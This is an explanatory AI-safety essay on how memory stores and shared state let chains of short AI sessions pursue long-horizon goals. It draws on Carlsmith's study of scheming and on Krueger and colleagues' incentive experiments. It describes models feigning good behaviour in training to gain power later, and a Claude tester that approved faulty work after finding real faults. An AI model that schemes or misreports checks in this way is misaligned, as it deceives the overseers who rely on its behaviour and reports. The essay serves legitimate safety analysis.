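# Persistent memory and shared state linking short AI episodes into an effective long horizon

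## Short AI sessions and the memory that connects them

An AI system usually works on a long task in pieces. A language model runs for a while and stops, and a new run continues from the files the earlier one left. Each bounded run is a *session*, a series of sessions aimed at one result is a *project*, and anything that outlasts a session and that a later session can read is a *store*. Stores range from a text file of notes to a large shared database. They matter to AI safety because one proposal for automating AI research safely depends on sessions being short. The proposal assumes that if training never rewards a model for anything beyond the present hour, the model is unlikely to acquire longer-term aims. But a store allows a series of short sessions to carry out longer-term work.

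### Models, context and training

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. Anything else that affects the output must be in the *context window*, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once. This text includes the instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of opened files and the output of programs. Developers measure it in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. They turn a model into an *agent* by letting it use tools in a loop, in which it issues a command, receives the result in its context and issues the next command.

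When a session ends, the model loses its context. The next session starts with the same weights and an empty context window, so yesterday's failed experiment has no effect on it unless something puts a record of the failure into that window. Larger windows help only partly. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills. This is partly because every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens form *n*² pairs, and the model gets worse at tracking these relationships as *n* grows.

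Much of the training that makes a model useful as an agent is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, and some process gives the attempt a score, called the *reward*. For example, a program might run the model's code and give 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights slightly to make actions that led to high scores more likely in similar situations. Each change is a *training update*, and together the updates shape the *policy*, the model's rule for choosing what to do next based on what is in its context. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long study of whether training might produce models that deceive their developers, warns against concluding from this that the model wants reward, because the updates favour certain behaviour but leave open which objectives, if any, form inside the model.

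### Research as a set of bounded tasks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gave the fullest early account of automating research in pieces. Drexler pointed out that research consists of loosely coupled technical jobs, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips, none of which requires universal competence. Automating these jobs one after another speeds up AI research without the single self-improving agent that many writers on advanced AI had pictured. He called the end state "comprehensive AI services", a pool of services that includes the service of developing new ones.

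Drexler writes that services are typically "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In his standard example, a translation system may draw on deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but its task starts with a text and ends with the translation. Building a better translation system and designing the system that builds it are also bounded tasks. Drexler says the same of the managerial work around research, which includes consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, monitoring quality, and upgrading whatever falls short. Products with a fixed purpose are also well suited to testing before anyone relies on them.

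The safety argument starts from Nick Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with a wide range of final goals would find it useful to preserve themselves, gain resources and increase their abilities. Drexler replies that this range covers only goals that concern the future at large. A system whose task ends with the sentence or design it is working on would waste effort by acquiring resources, and pressure for efficiency during development would tend to remove even the planning for it.

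*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, criticizes it for neglecting foundation models, the large general-purpose models that now serve as the basis for many applications. The report had suggested a world in which developers train a separate system from scratch for each task. If one general model does the coding, the benchmark design and the architecture search, its training no longer confines it to any one of them. Any limit on its scope then has to come from how people run the model, which means from the session.

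### Why short episodes looked safer

*Scheming AIs* uses "episode" for the span of time that training directly pressures a model to optimize over (many authors use the word more loosely, for any single run). The study is mainly about the danger of a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model must care about what happens after the episode ends, which for a one-hour episode means more than an hour ahead.

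Suppose a model in training spends ten minutes of its hour reserving computing time for next week's runs. The score at the end of the hour reflects the ten lost minutes but not next week's benefit, so over many updates, training makes such detours rarer. If the score covered a month, the detour might raise it, and training would then strengthen whatever in the model produced the detour. Long episodes also add risk from models whose goals stop at the episode's end. Carlsmith notes that such a model can still seek power and feign good behaviour before then, especially when the end is far off.

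This gives a model less reason to develop long-run aims, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Training may be slack, in Carlsmith's term, and leave in place habits that slightly reduce reward. A model that somehow already had an aim extending to next month could also score well in every short episode to preserve it, in which case the short episodes would never penalise that aim.

### What passes from one session to the next

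Drexler's design relies on AI systems that keep no memory between tasks. He observes that a computer's memory is a separate physical part, so engineers can cleanly separate performing a task from cumulative learning. They can apply fixed, memory-free copies of a system to one problem after another and obtain "history-blind, single-move decisions". He lists such decisions as one condition that hinders collusion between AI systems, and repeated decisions in which every party can observe what the others did as one that helps it.

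Yet research builds on earlier research, and Drexler's own architecture for engineering design caches new designs in a "shared library" for later work. A session that reads from such a library can use earlier work. If it also writes there, its work moves some way towards the repeated, observable decisions on the other list. Drexler did not claim to have closed this gap, which arises because the library can persist even when each session is short. He warned that coupled services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and called for study of the conditions that would prevent it.

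The passage of work from one session to the next is the *handover*, and developers arrange it in several ways.

The least visible is a summary. When a context window is nearly full, the surrounding software asks the model to condense it and starts a new window from the result. Anthropic calls this compaction. In its coding agent, Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and details of the implementation and drops redundant tool output, and the model carries on with that summary and the five files it used last. The user sees one unbroken conversation. Compaction can lose a detail whose importance emerges only later, which is why the hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also keeps a permanent log of events outside the window, from which the agent can fetch any stretch again. (Anthropic's word for that log is "session", a different use from the one here.)

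An agent can also keep notes more deliberately, by writing to an ordinary file as it works and reopening it after its context resets. Anthropic's example is Claude playing a Pokémon game over thousands of steps. Without being told how to organise its notes, Claude recorded maps of explored regions, its achievements, which attacks worked against which opponents, and running tallies such as how many levels a creature had gained towards a target. It used these notes to resume training sequences in the game that lasted hours.

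In software projects, the code repository holds most of the memory that connects sessions. It stores the program and a history of every change. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* introduced a pattern, which the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) summarises, that starts from a broad request such as "build a browser". A first agent turns the request into a list of features, a progress file, a repository, a start-up script and a set of flags that record which features pass their tests. Later sessions work on one feature at a time. Even if it contains no written advice, a repository shapes later work because the next session has to build on the existing code.

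Retrieval databases suit material too large to open in full. Software converts each stored passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of a question and adds them to the context. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) compares this to human memory for particular experiences, and notes that these systems often struggle to find the most relevant item.

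Several agents post to a message board and read from it, possibly at the same time, so it can link concurrent sessions as well as successive ones. A store of this kind is *shared state*. *Persistent memory* is the narrower case in which later sessions of the same model or agent read and write the store.

A model's weights can also carry information from earlier sessions into later ones. Developers collect what happened in earlier sessions, train the model on it, and run later sessions with the updated version. Herd likens this to how humans learn facts and skills. What the model learns this way is stored in its weights, so people can't open and read it like a file. Each update requires a training run, and this training has sometimes damaged the model's existing abilities.

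| Store | Who writes it | Who reads it | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a full context | The model, at the software's request | The run that continues from it | Yes, but the omitted detail may be gone |
| Notes file | The agent, as it works | Later sessions of that agent | Yes |
| Code repository | Agents and people | Later sessions, people, and the computers that run the code | Yes, with effort that grows with its size |
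| Retrieval database | Software that files documents and agents' output | Any session whose query matches | The passages, yes; the embeddings, no |
| Message board | Any agent with access | Any agent with access | Yes, if the agents write plainly |
| Weights | The training algorithm | Every later session of the updated model | No |

People can read a memory store and still not know whether its contents are harmless. Herd gives the examples of a note about which folder certain reports belong in and a note that AI agents are a kind of person, both preserved by the same mechanism. The second note could change how a model applies a value such as "be helpful to people" without changing the value itself. Herd doubts that developers can neatly block this kind of learning while keeping the useful kind.

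### Forty sessions and one notebook

Suppose a laboratory wants a better training algorithm for small neural networks and gives the job to one model, in forty one-hour sessions. Each session starts with only the same half page of instructions in context, and stops after an hour whether or not the work is finished. Only a notebook, which is a single text file, and a repository with the code and its tests carry over between sessions. In the basic version, the model's weights stay fixed throughout. An automatic test measures how long the algorithm takes to train a small network to a set accuracy, so the laboratory can check each hour's work by its result.

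Suppose session 6 tries a new rule for the size of the training steps. The network's error explodes after two thousand steps, and the session records this in the notebook with a guess at the cause. Session 7 reads the entry and tries something else. Session 15 spends most of its hour reorganising the code and barely improves the algorithm, but that work lets session 20 run an experiment in five minutes instead of forty. By the last session, the two files hold a good deal of *cumulative state*, meaning the results, code, failures and plans that later work depends on, and without them session 40 would have to start where session 1 did.

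No run in this project lasts longer than an hour, but the project's *effective horizon*, the length of time over which the linked sessions together pursue one result, may be much longer. This raises the question of when linked sessions act as one extended process. A second question is whether training the model on sessions like these, with the notebook in place, would recreate the objectives spanning many episodes that short episodes were supposed to keep out. The laboratory might do such training, and session 15 suggests what could go wrong, since the model gave up progress in that hour for the sake of a later one. The laboratory could avoid the problem by wiping both files every hour if it could still get its algorithm that way, which depends on whether research can proceed without cumulative state.

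## What counts as an episode in training

Each of the forty sessions is limited to one hour, but that limit doesn't determine whether training can reward a model for work whose benefits appear five sessions later. That depends on how the laboratory computes scores and uses them to update the model. The safety argument for short sessions depends on how far ahead training can reward results, so a time limit alone isn't enough to support it.

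### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the natural-looking unit that designers pick, usually because they give a reward at the end of it. It might be a game for a chess program, a conversation for a chatbot, or an hour in the example of the forty sessions. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time over which an action's consequences can affect the model's training updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can respond to anything that happens after 1 July, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months. It may be far shorter, and finding out how much shorter requires looking at the training algorithm.

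The unit that designers treat as an episode can be too small. Language models first learn by predicting the next token. In a transformer, the standard design for such models, what the model computes at one token remains available when it predicts later ones, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to reduce errors on later tokens. Carlsmith uses this case to warn that anyone who treated each prediction as an episode would wrongly conclude that training never pushes the model to prepare for anything further ahead.

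It can also be too large. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research's analysis of models that aim to be selected by training, reinforcement learning strengthens an individual action based on its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. With a discount factor γ, a reward *k* steps later is multiplied by γ^*k*. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the learner *myopic*. If each step is a whole session and γ is 0.9, a reward 25 sessions away counts for about 7% of its value.

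Carlsmith concludes, after talking to three researchers who know reinforcement learning better than he does, that at least some algorithms don't strengthen a model's tendency to give up reward now for more later, even when that tendency collects more reward overall. Some people suspect the opposite, and so think that none of these settings matter much. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can each day either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Tuesday's agent gets 10 for giving or 11 for taking if Monday's agent gave, and 0 or 1 if Monday's agent took. Taking is worth exactly 1 more in both cases, so an algorithm that compares actions by same-day reward strengthens taking every day, even though agents that always gave would average 10 a day and agents that always took would average 1. Tuesday's update adjusts only Tuesday's choice, so it doesn't strengthen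 Monday's choice to give.

Carlsmith was left with a doubt about the case where the agent doesn't know which kind of day it is in and the algorithm scales each update by how far the reward exceeded expectation. An agent that expected 5 and got 10 would receive a large update, which might reinforce the policy that led to the good day. This concern doesn't apply to *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The inherited 10 units raise the probability of whichever action the agent took that day, giving or taking. These increases cancel exactly when weighted by how often the agent takes each action, leaving only the 1-unit difference. The inherited reward makes individual updates noisier without biasing their average.

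### An objection to the definition

A commenter on Carlsmith's text thinks the concept of an incentivized episode is confused. Carlsmith writes that we can know "by definition" that training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything beyond the episode. The commenter replies that we can know by definition which events cause the updates, but that what the updates encourage is an empirical question. For example, developers with superb tools for reading a model's internal workings could reward, within the hour, whatever patterns indicate concern for next month. Every update would depend on that hour alone, yet training would still push for a long-run aim about as directly as anything could. The commenter prefers to call the episode "incentivizing" and thinks directness is a distraction, because someone who keeps *x* small also keeps *x*² small, whichever of the two they think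 they are adjusting.

For a less exotic test, suppose a grader reads the notebook at the end of each hour and rewards notes that look likely to help the next session. No later result affects the score, so the incentivized episode is one hour on Carlsmith's definition, even though the model earns reward for helping later sessions. Carlsmith observes that a grader who could predict consequences perfectly would produce the same updates as one who waited for them. He also grants that when a longer-term goal earns more reward, it is natural to say that training pressures the model towards it, but he still leaves predicted consequences out of his definition. I think the objection is therefore right about "by definition", because a one-hour incentivized episode doesn't show that training favours one-hour aims.

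 The commenter allowed that the correction might be slight in practice, moving the conclusion from "this can't happen" to "this should be rare".

In the sense that matters for the safety argument, the incentivized episode extends as far as later results change how strongly training reinforces *the earlier action*. A notebook makes this boundary harder to draw, because a note from session 15 changes session 16's score, which then changes the weights. A loose reading of the definition would therefore include session 16, since a consequence of the note affected an update. Another comment, under a copy of Carlsmith's text, suggests including everything on a path from an action to a reward, which would also include the notebook. Both readings are too broad, because generosity on Monday also affects Tuesday's update, but training doesn't reward Monday's action for that effect. A laboratory could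 check how far the episode extends by holding session 15 fixed, varying what happens in session 16, and checking whether the credit for session 15's actions changes.

### Three ways to train on the forty sessions

Suppose first that the laboratory restores the notebook and the repository to their original state every hour, and scores each hour by its own result. Nothing that session 15 writes can reach session 16. Training therefore discourages tidying the code for later use, just as it discouraged reserving computing time for next week. The incentivized episode is one hour, the same length as the session, provided the laboratory has also blocked less obvious routes between sessions, such as a temporary file left on a shared machine. However, the forty sessions no longer form a project, because none can build on the work of earlier ones.

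If the laboratory keeps both files but still scores each hour separately, session 15's reorganisation of the code speeds up session 20's experiment and raises session 20's score. The update then strengthens what session 20 did, including reading the notebook and running the quick experiment. Session 15 still gets the poor score of its own hour. Under a plain policy gradient method, the incentivized episode is therefore still one hour, and training discourages the reorganisation just as it did when the files were wiped. Sessions would probably become good at using a notebook but bad at keeping one. This is only a tendency, because the same weights read and write the notebook, and training on one task may change the other in ways that are hard to predict.

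A small choice in how credit is calculated can upset this. To reduce noise, many algorithms compare each score with an average. If the laboratory takes that average over the forty sessions of one project, a note from session 15 that improves session 16's score also raises the average, which reduces session 15's credit. An average over separate copies of the project doesn't have this effect.

The remaining arrangement keeps both files and gives one score after session 40, which the training algorithm applies to the actions of every session. If the reorganisation in session 15 led to a better final algorithm, training reinforces that reorganisation. The incentivized episode is now the whole project, with forty hours of running time spread over perhaps weeks, even though each run is short. Discounting reduces the influence of the final score on earlier sessions only gradually. With a discount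 factor of 0.9 per session, session 15 would still get about 7% of the credit for the final result. A later section covers how algorithms identify the notes that deserve the credit.

Developers have practical reasons to move in this direction, because if a laboratory scores each hour separately, its notebooks may deteriorate. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Alibaba that uses reinforcement learning to train language models for agents that solve a long sequence of tasks in one environment. Such an agent keeps updating its own context with what it has learned, with the aim of doing progressively better on later tasks. This is close to the end-of-project arrangement, because what the agent records during one task is supposed to help it with another.

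### A game against one's past self

The arrangement with hourly scores and a surviving notebook has a simpler precedent. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learning algorithms that change the inputs they will later face, an effect it called *auto-induced distributional shift*. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A model that writes in a notebook and later reads it also changes its own inputs.

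They defined four terms for incentives. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden* from that learner. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it shows the behaviour. In these terms, wiping the files removes the incentive to write a time-consuming handover note. Keeping the files and scoring each hour separately leaves the incentive present but hides it from a plain policy gradient method, and scoring the finished project reveals it.

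A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of bad luck or too little data, which makes revealed and hidden incentives hard to tell apart in a realistic setting. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any revealed incentive. They called these environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code.

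One of them is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous move. The reward at each step is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating, but it puts the learner in the upper row at the next step, where each entry is 1 lower. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2.

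The learner in the main experiment is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. It receives no observation, so its choice can't depend on which row it is in. Training used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with γ = 0. If *p* is the probability of cooperating, the long-run average reward is (*p* − 1)/2, which rises by 1/2 for each unit of *p*. With the previous move held fixed, the expected one-step reward falls by 1/2 for each unit of *p*. These slopes are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the game clearly shows whether a given algorithm follows the one-step reward or the long-run average.

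The designers wanted myopic behaviour, so a learner passes the test by defecting. The plain learners passed and almost never settled on cooperation. In a companion test of ordinary prediction, the learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but can reduce later error by more than that. Learners trained by plain gradient descent, which adjusts parameters to reduce the current error, also passed this test because they did not adopt that strategy.

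### Selection and habit

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added an *outer loop*, which selects among learners while the ordinary algorithm, the inner loop, trains them. They mostly used *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel. Every *T* steps, the outer loop ranks the learners by their reward on the last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The inner loop still had γ = 0 and the reward table stayed the same, but the learners often cooperated when the population was large and *T* was small.

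A possible explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale. Cooperating yields a net gain in reward within two steps, so a process that compares total reward over ten steps should favour it. The paper tests this explanation alone by replacing population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximises the summed reward over the last *T* steps. Cooperation appeared when *T* was greater than 1 and disappeared at *T* = 1, as the explanation predicts.

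But population-based training produced cooperation even at *T* = 1, when the outer loop uses the reward from a single step rather than a longer period. The proposed explanation is that a learner's present policy correlates with its past moves. A learner that usually cooperates probably cooperated at the last step, so it is probably in the better row of the table. A policy gradient update credits the inherited reward to whichever action comes next, so the effect averages out, but selection copies the whole policy, including the tendency to cooperate that earned the reward.

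They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the copy scores 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated in that environment, while the original defector scores −1/2 because it had defected in its own. The outer loop then overwrites the original with the copy. If the example continues under the same reward table, both defectors next score −1/2, below the cooperators' 0, and the outer loop starts replacing them with cooperators. Short intervals between outer-loop updates give more chances for these replacements, and large populations are more likely to contain a few strongly cooperative learners to copy.

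Correlation can produce cooperation without any outer loop. *Q-learning* estimates how much reward each action brings, called its Q-value, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In the version that Krueger and colleagues tested, γ was 0, the learner picked a random action one time in ten, and each Q-value was the average reward that had followed the action so far. If the learner's past were equally often cooperative and defecting, whatever it did now, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and it would learn to defect. But a learner with a settled habit has a past made up mostly of its preferred action. By the reward table, defecting then averages about −0.45 for a learner that prefers to defect, and cooperating averages about −0.05 for one that prefers to cooperate. These averages are accurate, but part of the difference between them comes from the learner's earlier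 moves.

Cooperation is never quite stable. Occasionally the learner defects at random after cooperating and earns 1/2, which raises the Q-value of defecting until it exceeds that of cooperating. The learner then defects several times in a row and gets −1/2 for every defection after the first, which lowers the Q-value of defecting again. In the runs where this cycle occurred, both Q-values stayed around −0.07 and the learner cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

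That happened in 3 of the 5 runs shown in the main text, and in 10 of 30 when more were run. Some of the learners were still cooperating when the runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, the result depended on the starting conditions. Each learner was given one artificial memory, of defecting after a defection and receiving −1/2, and the game began from a cooperative past. Without that start, the learner always came to defect. So the experiment proves that an algorithm with γ = 0 can end up acting against its immediate reward, but gives little reason to think that it commonly will.

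### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *context swapping*. They train *N* learners in *N* copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step, in a fixed rotation. A learner that cooperates then leaves the better row of the table to the next learner to arrive. This raises a competitor's score, so selection stops favouring cooperation. If *N* is larger than the interval *T*, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop has made its next selection.

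In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain learners, and none of the Q-learners still cooperated most of the time. Swapping worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation was still as high as 20%.

It failed in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that user's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Audiences drifted by design, so the experiment tested whether an outer loop would make them drift more. With 20 recommenders and selection every 10 steps, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed more and the mix of users changed sooner. Typically a single type of user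 dominated after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before selection can favor raising its score by changing the audience.

Swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in the recommender simulation, and without the outer loop it mainly hindered learning. The researchers had doubted beforehand that swapping would suit this simulation. The copies start with the same audience and then diverge, so the best recommendation in one copy may be a poor one in another, and a recommender that keeps moving between copies can't adapt to any of them.

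### From the game to the notebook

In a note-taking version of the game, cooperating means spending part of the hour on a note for the next session, and defecting means spending the whole hour on the session's own score. A session that inherits a note and writes none gets 1/2, the best result in the table. One that inherits nothing and still writes a note gets −1. Writing a note lowers the writer's score by 1/2 and raises the reader's by 1. Plain policy gradient training with hourly scores would gradually eliminate such notes. They could return if the laboratory trained many variants of the model, let each keep its own notebook, and regularly replaced low-scoring variants with copies of high-scoring ones. This selection could favor notes even though nobody rewarded them directly, because the variants that write good notes would also inherit them.

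Context swapping would then mean giving each variant a notebook that another variant wrote. This works only if the variants differ. If every session runs the same weights, every notebook comes from a writer with the same habits, so a model that writes good notes still tends to receive good notes, and swapping doesn't remove the correlation it was meant to break. Research notebooks would also diverge, as the recommenders' audiences did, and a session in the middle of one line of experiments can do little with notes from another.

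Few laboratories would deliberately run such a competition, but weaker outer loops are hard to avoid. Carlsmith gives the example of a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, with developers keeping the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to do well in the last would have an advantage. He notes that researchers also add a layer of selection when they try several training methods and keep the most successful. For the forty sessions, this could happen if the laboratory scored each hour separately while training eight versions, then released the one whose projects ended best. As *Scheming AIs* cautions, this kind of selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent. Choosing one version out of eight provides three bits of information, while training makes a great many updates to billions of weights. The choice would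 have more effect if it were repeated over many generations of models.

The experiments are evidence about algorithms, but their one-number learner leaves out most of what might matter in a language model. It can't read a note, or learn to write one only when the next session will need it. It also starts from a random number, whereas a language model starts from vast amounts of human text, in which people document their code and leave instructions for colleagues. Such a model might keep writing notes under hourly scores because it imitates those people, or because training was too weak to remove the habit. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the general point that a myopic training goal doesn't ensure that a model learns myopic computation or behaviour. A later section covers goals that reach beyond the incentivized episode. But selection is less practical for large language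 models, because a thousand one-number learners are enough to search the number's whole range, while a thousand copies of a large language model would be enormously expensive to train.

Later work has added more theory than replication. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) analyses two copies of a Q-learner that play each other repeatedly. If their starting values are optimistic enough, they move from always defecting to changing their move after a bad result, then to a cooperative policy known as Pavlov, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The starting values matter here, as they did in 2020. But these learners used a discount factor of 0.6, so they gave weight to future reward, which makes their cooperation less surprising than that of a learner with γ = 0.

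Nobody appears to have published the corresponding test on a language model. Researchers would train models on a note-taking version of the game, reward them only for the current session, and measure how often they still give up reward to write notes that help the next one. A second group of models, trained the same way but with the notebook wiped between sessions, would show how much of the note-writing was habit.

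## When linked sessions amount to one long process

Training determines which results earn reward, but not how the model's sessions will work together afterwards. A laboratory could train a model on one-hour episodes, wiping the files each time, and later run it for forty one-hour sessions that share a notebook. Those sessions could progress like one researcher working a forty-hour week. Whether they do depends mainly on what the notebook contains and how later sessions use it.

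### One policy with a limited view of its past

Let *x*ₖ be the task for session *k*, *m*ₖ the store when the session starts, and *h*ₖ the record of everything that happens in it. With fixed weights and a fixed set of tools, each possible record has a probability π(*h*ₖ | *x*ₖ, *m*ₖ) that depends only on the task and the store. When the session ends, an *update rule* U turns the old store and the record into the next store:

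*m*ₖ₊₁ = U(*m*ₖ, *h*ₖ)

In the forty-session project, U keeps the notebook and the repository as the session left them, but other update rules do more. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called dreaming, which searches past sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes and revises the agents' memory, with or without a person's approval. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads the existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new store without duplicates or outdated entries and leaves the original intact.

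Applying the rule twice gives *m*₃ = U(U(*m*₁, *h*₁), *h*₂), so session 3 can respond to anything from sessions 1 and 2 that survived both updates. The probability of a whole project is the product of the terms for its sessions:

π(*h*₁ | *x*₁, *m*₁) × π(*h*₂ | *x*₂, *m*₂) × … × π(*h*₄₀ | *x*₄₀, *m*₄₀)

The product would have the same form for a single agent that remembered everything, with the full history *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ₋₁ in place of each *m*ₖ. The forty sessions therefore follow one policy over the whole project, and that policy depends on the past through the store.

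Being one policy in this sense is a weak property. If the laboratory wipes both files every hour, the product still exists, but every *m*ₖ equals *m*₁ and the effective horizon is one hour. The effective horizon grows only as more of the history affects later choices.

The linked sessions match the agent with full memory only if the store is *sufficient*, meaning that whenever two histories would leave the same store, the agent with full memory would make the same later choices after either. Suppose session 6 had written only "new step-size rule failed". That could mean that the network's error exploded after two thousand steps or that a typo crashed the program. An agent that remembered the typo would correct it and try the rule again, but session 7 can't tell which happened. Each session must also be able to use the notes as well as it would use its own memories, which it can't do if the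 notebook is too long to read in its hour.

Nobody can confirm in session 6 that a memory entry will be sufficient for the choices that come up in session 30, so developers tend to keep much more than a summary. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes a research agent, argues that written summaries can't reconstruct the working state of programs well enough to resume them reliably. *Epi* (2026) lists what an agent needs to continue an investigation: running jobs, code, intermediate results, and the reasons for earlier decisions.

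*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) defines the horizon H as the length of the sequence of actions that an agent must sustain to reach its goal. In the long-horizon setting, H is much greater than four other quantities: the context window, the lifetime of one session, the interval between a person's visits, and the typical time before some component fails. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, treat all four as obstacles for the surrounding software to overcome. The safety argument for short sessions relies on two of these same limits, the context window and the session's lifetime.

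### The arithmetic of forty handovers

Suppose each handover has the same chance *p* of passing on everything the next session needs, and errors in different handovers are independent. Then *n* handovers all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. The project has 39 handovers between sessions and one more from session 40 to the people who want the algorithm. If *p* is 99%, all forty succeed 67% of the time, and if *p* is 95%, only 13% of the time. If a check catches and corrects half of the errors before the next session reads the store, a *p* of 99% rises to 99.5%, and the chance that all forty succeed rises from 67% to 82%. A 90% chance that all forty succeed would require a *p* of about 99.74%.

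Real errors aren't independent. A confusing file layout may mislead session after session, and a model may copy a false entry from one summary into the next. If the average error rate stays the same, this clustering means that more projects finish without any error, but the rest have several.

A check can also share the weaknesses of the work it checks. When Anthropic had one copy of Claude test applications that another copy had built, the tester in early runs found real faults but talked itself into approving the work anyway. Its grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions. Ordinary software can do some of this checking instead. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a platform for projects that run for tens of hours across dozens of agent runs, with a person present only occasionally. The software checks each result before adding it to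 a ledger of cryptographically chained entries.

Under the formula *p*ⁿ, every error is also permanent, but later sessions can repair errors in code. If each session adds *e* errors on average, and each existing error has a chance *r* of repair in any session, the average number of errors settles at *e*/*r*. With *e* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.5, that average is 0.1 errors, compared with two after forty sessions without repairs.

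In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports something like this steady state from a project at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which hundreds of agents built a web browser together. When Lin's team required every code change to be fully correct, a single typing error could halt the system because many agents would rush to fix it and overwrite each other's work. The team then allowed some errors, and the error rate stayed small and constant.

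That works because running broken code usually exposes the fault. But if session 6 wrongly records in a notebook that a good idea doesn't work, later sessions will avoid the idea, and nothing they do will expose the mistake. A false report of success is easier to catch, since a later session will probably try to build on it.

### Data, plan and objective

Projects whose sessions pass on equally accurate information can still differ in how far those sessions form one process. A project has continuity of *data* if later sessions act on what earlier ones produced. It has continuity of *plan* if later sessions carry out steps that earlier ones planned. It has continuity of *objective* if the sessions keep working towards the same result and change the plan when it no longer serves that result.

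A laboratory can test for each by editing the store. It could change a recorded measurement and see whether later experiments change, or reorder the list of planned experiments and see whether the sessions follow the new order. To test for continuity of objective, it could block a step the plan depends on. Sessions that share only a plan would stop or repeat that step, while sessions with a common objective would look for another way to speed up training.

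In the forty-session project, each hourly session gets its objective from the same half page of instructions. The sessions can therefore share an objective even if none of them would sacrifice anything in its own hour to benefit a later one, and the laboratory can redirect the whole project by rewriting the half page. The laboratory has less control if the objective is in a file that the sessions can edit. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project in which the overall plan and the accuracy target were in a file that Claude could update as it worked. Even when the instructions are fixed, a note in memory can change their effect. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* gives the example of a note that AI agents are a kind of person.

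Strangers who edit the same codebase often have little continuity beyond the data. Someone fixes a bug in a public library, and a year later someone else builds a feature on the fix without knowing what the first person wanted. The library may contain decades of work without anyone having pursued a single result for that long. A long history in the store is therefore poor evidence of a long effective horizon.

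A hospital ward has all three continuities. Staff use the shift log to pass on a patient's temperature, the drugs given and the treatment plan. If a drug runs out at night, the nurse on duty looks for a substitute, because the aim is the patient's recovery and the plan is only a means to it. That aim comes mostly from the nurse's training and the hospital's rules, and would remain if the log were lost. The ward can pursue a patient's recovery for weeks, although everyone who provides the care goes home after a shift. Of these cases, the ward is closest to the forty sessions.

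Insects are a harder case. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word *stigmergy* in 1959 for coordination through traces left in the environment. Termites deposit pellets of soil, which prompt other termites to add more at the same spot, and pillars and walls rise. If someone breaks a wall, the colony repairs it. In a limited way, the colony passes the test for continuity of objective, although no termite has a plan of the nest or aims to complete it. A process can keep returning to one result because of how its members respond to a shared store, so examining one member alone may not reveal this tendency.

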